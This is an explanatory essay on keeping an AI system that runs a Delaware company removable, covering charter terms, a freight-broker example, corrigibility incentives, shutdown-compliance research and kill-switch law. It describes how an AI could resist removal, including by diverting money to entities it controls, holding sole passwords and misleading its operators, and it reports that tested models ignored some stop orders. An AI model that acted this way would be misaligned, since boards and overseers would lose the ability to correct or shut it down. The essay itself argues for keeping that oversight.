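4. Removal carries no penalty. A loan that falls due when the board changes can persuade stockholders to keep directors they would rather replace. The equivalents for an AI system are a large termination fee and a license under which the company loses its own data when it leaves.

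5. Ordinary turnout is enough to change the rules. Nobody can meet an 85% requirement if only 80% of the shares vote. If *T* is the lowest turnout a drafter expects, and *s* is the largest share of the votes cast that opponents should ever need, the requirement should be no more than *s* × *T* of all shares. With 70% turnout and a limit of 75% of the votes cast, that is 52.5%, barely more than the simple majority of all shares that Delaware already requires for a charter amendment.

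6. Special powers lapse unless disinterested holders renew them. An AI system may never die or retire, so its powers need an end date. Disinterested holders are those who don't build or supply the system or vote as it directs.

7. A deadlock leads to a result that the charter states in advance. A court had to order the sale of TransPerfect because its two owners could not settle their feud. If a tied vote leaves everything as it was, an AI system can stay in charge with the support of only half the board.

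Delaware law requires few of these rules, so most of them protect a company only if someone writes them into its charter. The best time to do that is before the AI system has any influence over the drafting.

### A freight company run by an AI

Suppose an AI system runs a Delaware freight broker. It sets prices, hires trucking firms, pays suppliers and drafts the papers for five human directors, whom the stockholders elect every year. The company has 100 million shares, of which the system's supplier owns 20 million. The charter defines the other 80 million as eligible shares, except for any whose votes the system decides. It contains these terms:

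1. A majority of the directors can suspend or replace the system at any time, for any reason. So can the holders of a majority of the eligible shares.
2. Only eligible shares vote on electing directors and filling vacancies. Neither the system nor its supplier may propose candidates.
3. No bylaw or contract may delay the system's replacement, require anyone else's consent to it, or make it cost more than three months of the supplier's fees.
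4. The board can't issue voting shares unless a majority of the votes cast by eligible shares approves.
5. The system's authority ends after two years unless a majority of the votes cast by eligible shares renews it.
6. If the directors tie on whether to keep the system, it may only complete existing orders until they or the stockholders decide.

Only eligible shares vote on changes to these terms, so a change the board has proposed needs more than 40 million votes. If 60 million eligible shares vote, more than two-thirds of them must approve the change. If the supplier could also vote its 20 million shares against it, more than 50 million of those 60 million, or 83%, would have to approve it.

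These exclusions are probably valid, since the Delaware Supreme Court has let a railroad's charter limit votes according to who held the shares. But that charter reduced large holders' votes without canceling them. The stockholders' power in term 1 has to be in the charter because a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that let stockholders dismiss officers.

The table tests the charter against five changes that would make the system harder to remove.

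| Change | How it would protect the system | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Filling vacancies | Two directors resign, and the other three appoint people the system suggested | Term 2 |
| Issuing shares | The board sells 100 million new voting shares to an investor who always follows the system's advice | Term 4 |
| Amending bylaws | The board requires 90 days' notice of any meeting about the system | Term 3, because the charter outranks the bylaws |
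| Signing contracts | A new loan falls due if the company replaces the system | Term 3, in most cases |
| Moving assets | The company pays an outside firm, which the system also runs, for "routing services" | Nothing reliable |

Without terms 2 and 4, the directors normally wouldn't have to ask stockholders before filling the vacancies or issuing shares the charter had already authorized. A court might later disregard shares that the board issued to protect the system, as in *Johnston v. Pedersen*, but someone would have to sue and prove that the board issued them for that purpose.

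Term 3 protects the company less well against a lender than against its own board. Courts tend to let an outsider keep its contract rights unless it knowingly took part in the directors' wrongdoing. A charter is a public document that a lender's lawyers would normally read, so a large bank would find it hard to claim it didn't know what the charter said, though a small supplier might succeed.

Moving assets is the one change the charter does not cover. Delaware normally requires a stockholder vote before a company sells substantially all of its assets, which would stop the system from moving the whole business at once. But payments of $1.5 million a month look like ordinary spending, and they would move $54 million in three years. If the recipient were one of Shawn Bayern's zero-member LLCs, the freight company could replace its own system but could not remove the one that held the money.

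A seventh term could require any company the system runs to adopt the same charter terms before it receives money. But this would be hard to enforce, because LLC agreements are private and the directors depend on documents the system drafts. A list of approved payees, kept by people who don't report to the system, and an auditor chosen by the stockholders would give better protection.

### Protecting limits without protecting the AI

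A rule that is hard to change does the most damage when it keeps the AI system in its position, but it can be useful when it limits what the system may do. The freight company's charter might forbid whoever runs the business from booking drivers for more than ten hours a day, and require a two-thirds vote to relax that limit. The rule wouldn't entrench the system, because it would apply equally to a replacement.

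Some terms look like limits on the system but protect its position. "Only this system may approve a route" resembles a safety rule, but it would have no purpose once the company had replaced the system. A ban on interrupting the system while it monitors vehicle safety is worse, because if the monitoring never stops, nobody would ever be allowed to switch the system off.

A serious objection to making removal easy is that owners could remove a system for acting safely. Suppose the charter doesn't limit drivers' hours, but the system refuses to book exhausted drivers, which costs the company $10 million a year. The owners can vote it out and install one that accepts the bookings, which makes the roads more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic made the bodies that guard their missions hard for investors to remove partly because of this kind of worry.

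Setting separate voting thresholds would answer much of the objection. A simple majority could replace the system, but relaxing the limit on hours would require two-thirds of the votes cast by eligible shares and the consent of an outside safety body. The owners could still dismiss a system they disliked, but its replacement would be bound by the same limit. Tightening the limit could require only a board vote, because a limit that is too strict usually costs money rather than causing deaths.

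This works better for limits an inspector can check, such as a cap on driving hours, than for vague ones like "operate safely", which let the owners choose a system whose idea of safety suits them. If the old system was more cautious than the written limits required, that extra caution would also be lost when it was replaced. And a written limit has no effect if the new system's software doesn't follow it, so an independent tester should check each replacement before it takes over.

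That tester creates a new risk, because it could keep the old system in place forever by failing every candidate. If a replacement fails, the company should therefore run on a backup until another replacement passes, even if the old system would do the job better.

Owners with two-thirds of the votes might still persuade the safety body to relax a limit that protects the public. Public law protects better against that because owners can't repeal it. Making the AI system unremovable would protect drivers only while its judgment stayed good, and nobody could remove it if its judgment got worse.

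### What the board needs on the day

Suppose the directors vote to replace the freight company's system. If it holds the only administrator passwords, it can go on signing contracts, and the bank will keep making the payments it orders until someone persuades the bank to stop. If the terms agreed with 400 trucking firms exist only in its files, its replacement will have no record of which loads are due or what they cost. If nothing can take over, a company that takes in $2 million a day could lose $30 million in revenue over three working weeks. Directors would tolerate a lot to avoid that loss, so the lack of a backup protects the system from removal as effectively as a penalty clause would.

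Account access is the easiest of these problems to fix. Two or three people should hold the master passwords and control the bank accounts, while the system uses limited credentials that those people can cancel. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose does the reverse by giving the master key to the AI manager. Records should be kept where the system can add entries but can't change or delete them, in a form that people can read without its help.

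The replacement could be an earlier version of the system, a rival product or enough trained staff to run a reduced service. The company should switch the main system off for a day every few months to test whether the replacement works. The drill would also give the directors their own estimate of what removal would cost, a figure they might otherwise have to get from the system.

Even a well-prepared board may act too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, may not work on AI agents that take irreversible actions. The freight company could hold any payment above $100,000 to a new payee for 24 hours, which would also make it harder to move assets out of the company. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that oversight can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using an autonomous agent. That is a good reason to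 delay only irreversible actions.

### Will the system accept removal?

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It must not deceive or manipulate them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including by making sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible. That last condition would close the gap in the freight company's charter, because the system could not set up a second company that nobody could correct.

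Corrigibility is hard to build because a system with almost any goal will achieve more of it if it keeps running. Rewarding the system for shutting down seems an obvious answer, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose a system scores 100 points for its normal work and *c* points for obeying a shutdown order, and there is a 50% chance that its operators will give one. By misleading them, it can cut that chance to 10%, but its work would then earn only 90 points. Its expected scores are:

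- if it is honest, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5*c* = 50 + 0.5*c*
- if it misleads them, 0.9 × 90 + 0.1*c* = 81 + 0.1*c*

The system expects more from misleading them than from honesty whenever *c* is below 77.5. Suppose it could instead behave badly on purpose, raising the chance of a shutdown to 90% and again cutting the value of its work to 90. It would then expect 9 + 0.9*c*, which is more than it expects from honesty whenever *c* is above 102.5. Setting *c* to 100, the most the system could get by working, removes both incentives in this example. Soares and colleagues proved more general versions of these results, but they found no design that met all their requirements.

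Severance pay raises a similar problem for companies. An executive has a reason to fight dismissal if it would bring no payout, but a very large payout is a reason to provoke it. The rule against penalties for removal therefore needs to be paired with a rule that AI systems and their suppliers should not profit from removal.

Later research has refined the problem without solving it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) recounts a 2017 result that a system will accept being switched off if it is trying to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. Building a system that tries to do what a human wants is an unsolved problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding that even a well-meaning system may resist being switched off if it has information that the human lacks. This is worrying for an AI-run company, because a system that handles every order will always know things that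 the company's directors don't.

Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral aim than specifying everything that humans value. Removal "for any reason" under the freight company's charter has the same advantage, because the directors don't have to prove that the system's goals are bad before they act. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops an earlier requirement that a system never cause its own shutdown, because a system may be right to encourage its shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The charter could likewise let the system ask the board to suspend it.

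*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether seven current models comply with stop orders. It inserted the orders into recorded sessions of software work and gave the models a tool for checking that an order came from a trusted operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of orders in one set of tasks, 3.6% in another and 1.4% in sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

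Without the checking tool, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of the orders in the second set of tasks, up from none. Biyani and colleagues also tested the models without the tool by hiding false stop orders in files the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen, which ignored many genuine orders, obeyed none. A company should therefore decide in advance who can order its system to stop and give the system a way to verify the order. Otherwise a competitor might be able to shut the business down with a forged message.

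In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine, and some models gave finishing the work as their reason. These were coding tasks, and in two of the three settings the researchers replayed old sessions without carrying out the models' commands, so the results can't show how a system would behave if stopping meant losing control of a whole company. But they are a good reason for directors to cancel a system's credentials before telling it to stop.

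Passwords and backups are useful only while the system can't get around them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that nobody has demonstrated a technical constraint that would work on a system far more capable than its overseers. No charter term can make up for that, so the argument for keeping removal easy also supports removing a system while people still can.

### What the law already requires

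The European Union has the most detailed rules on human oversight. Article 14 of its AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to let people monitor the systems, override their output and halt them safely with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (European Commission, *Article 14*). These duties are not yet in force because a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

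The list of high-risk uses in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* includes AI systems that decide on promotions and dismissals, evaluate workers, or assign them tasks based on their behavior. Running a company is not itself a high-risk use, so if the freight company operated in Europe, its system would probably be high-risk when it managed staff but not when it set prices.

Article 14 also doesn't specify who chooses the human overseers. A company run by an AI system could give the job to people the system had picked, so the structure would still need the second drafting rule.

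Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires less than the original bill did. The original bill, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), would have required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control of critical infrastructure and return control to humans within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the system and review it every year. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which says the governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025, still describes it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

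Montana legislators removed the shutdown duty from the bill before it passed, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The Montana Code Annotated's current *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) only requires an operator to write a reasonable risk management policy, and only after deploying the system. Companies could still copy the deleted wording into their own charters, since it covers both the power to switch a system off and the means to keep operating without it.

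A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would go further, but only for the largest AI providers. It would require them to keep the ability to stop their systems and cut off users. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the provider sold access to them and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. After a serious incident, such as sabotage of a lawful shutdown order, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a provider up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee, though its sponsor wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

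Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. The federal bill names an official and lists the incidents, but is less specific about the effects of a shutdown. If the Secretary ordered the freight company's supplier to stop its model, every business the model ran would lose its manager at once, whatever its board wanted. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider requiring a way to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. A freight company that had already tested its own backup could keep its trucks moving without waiting for one to be provided.
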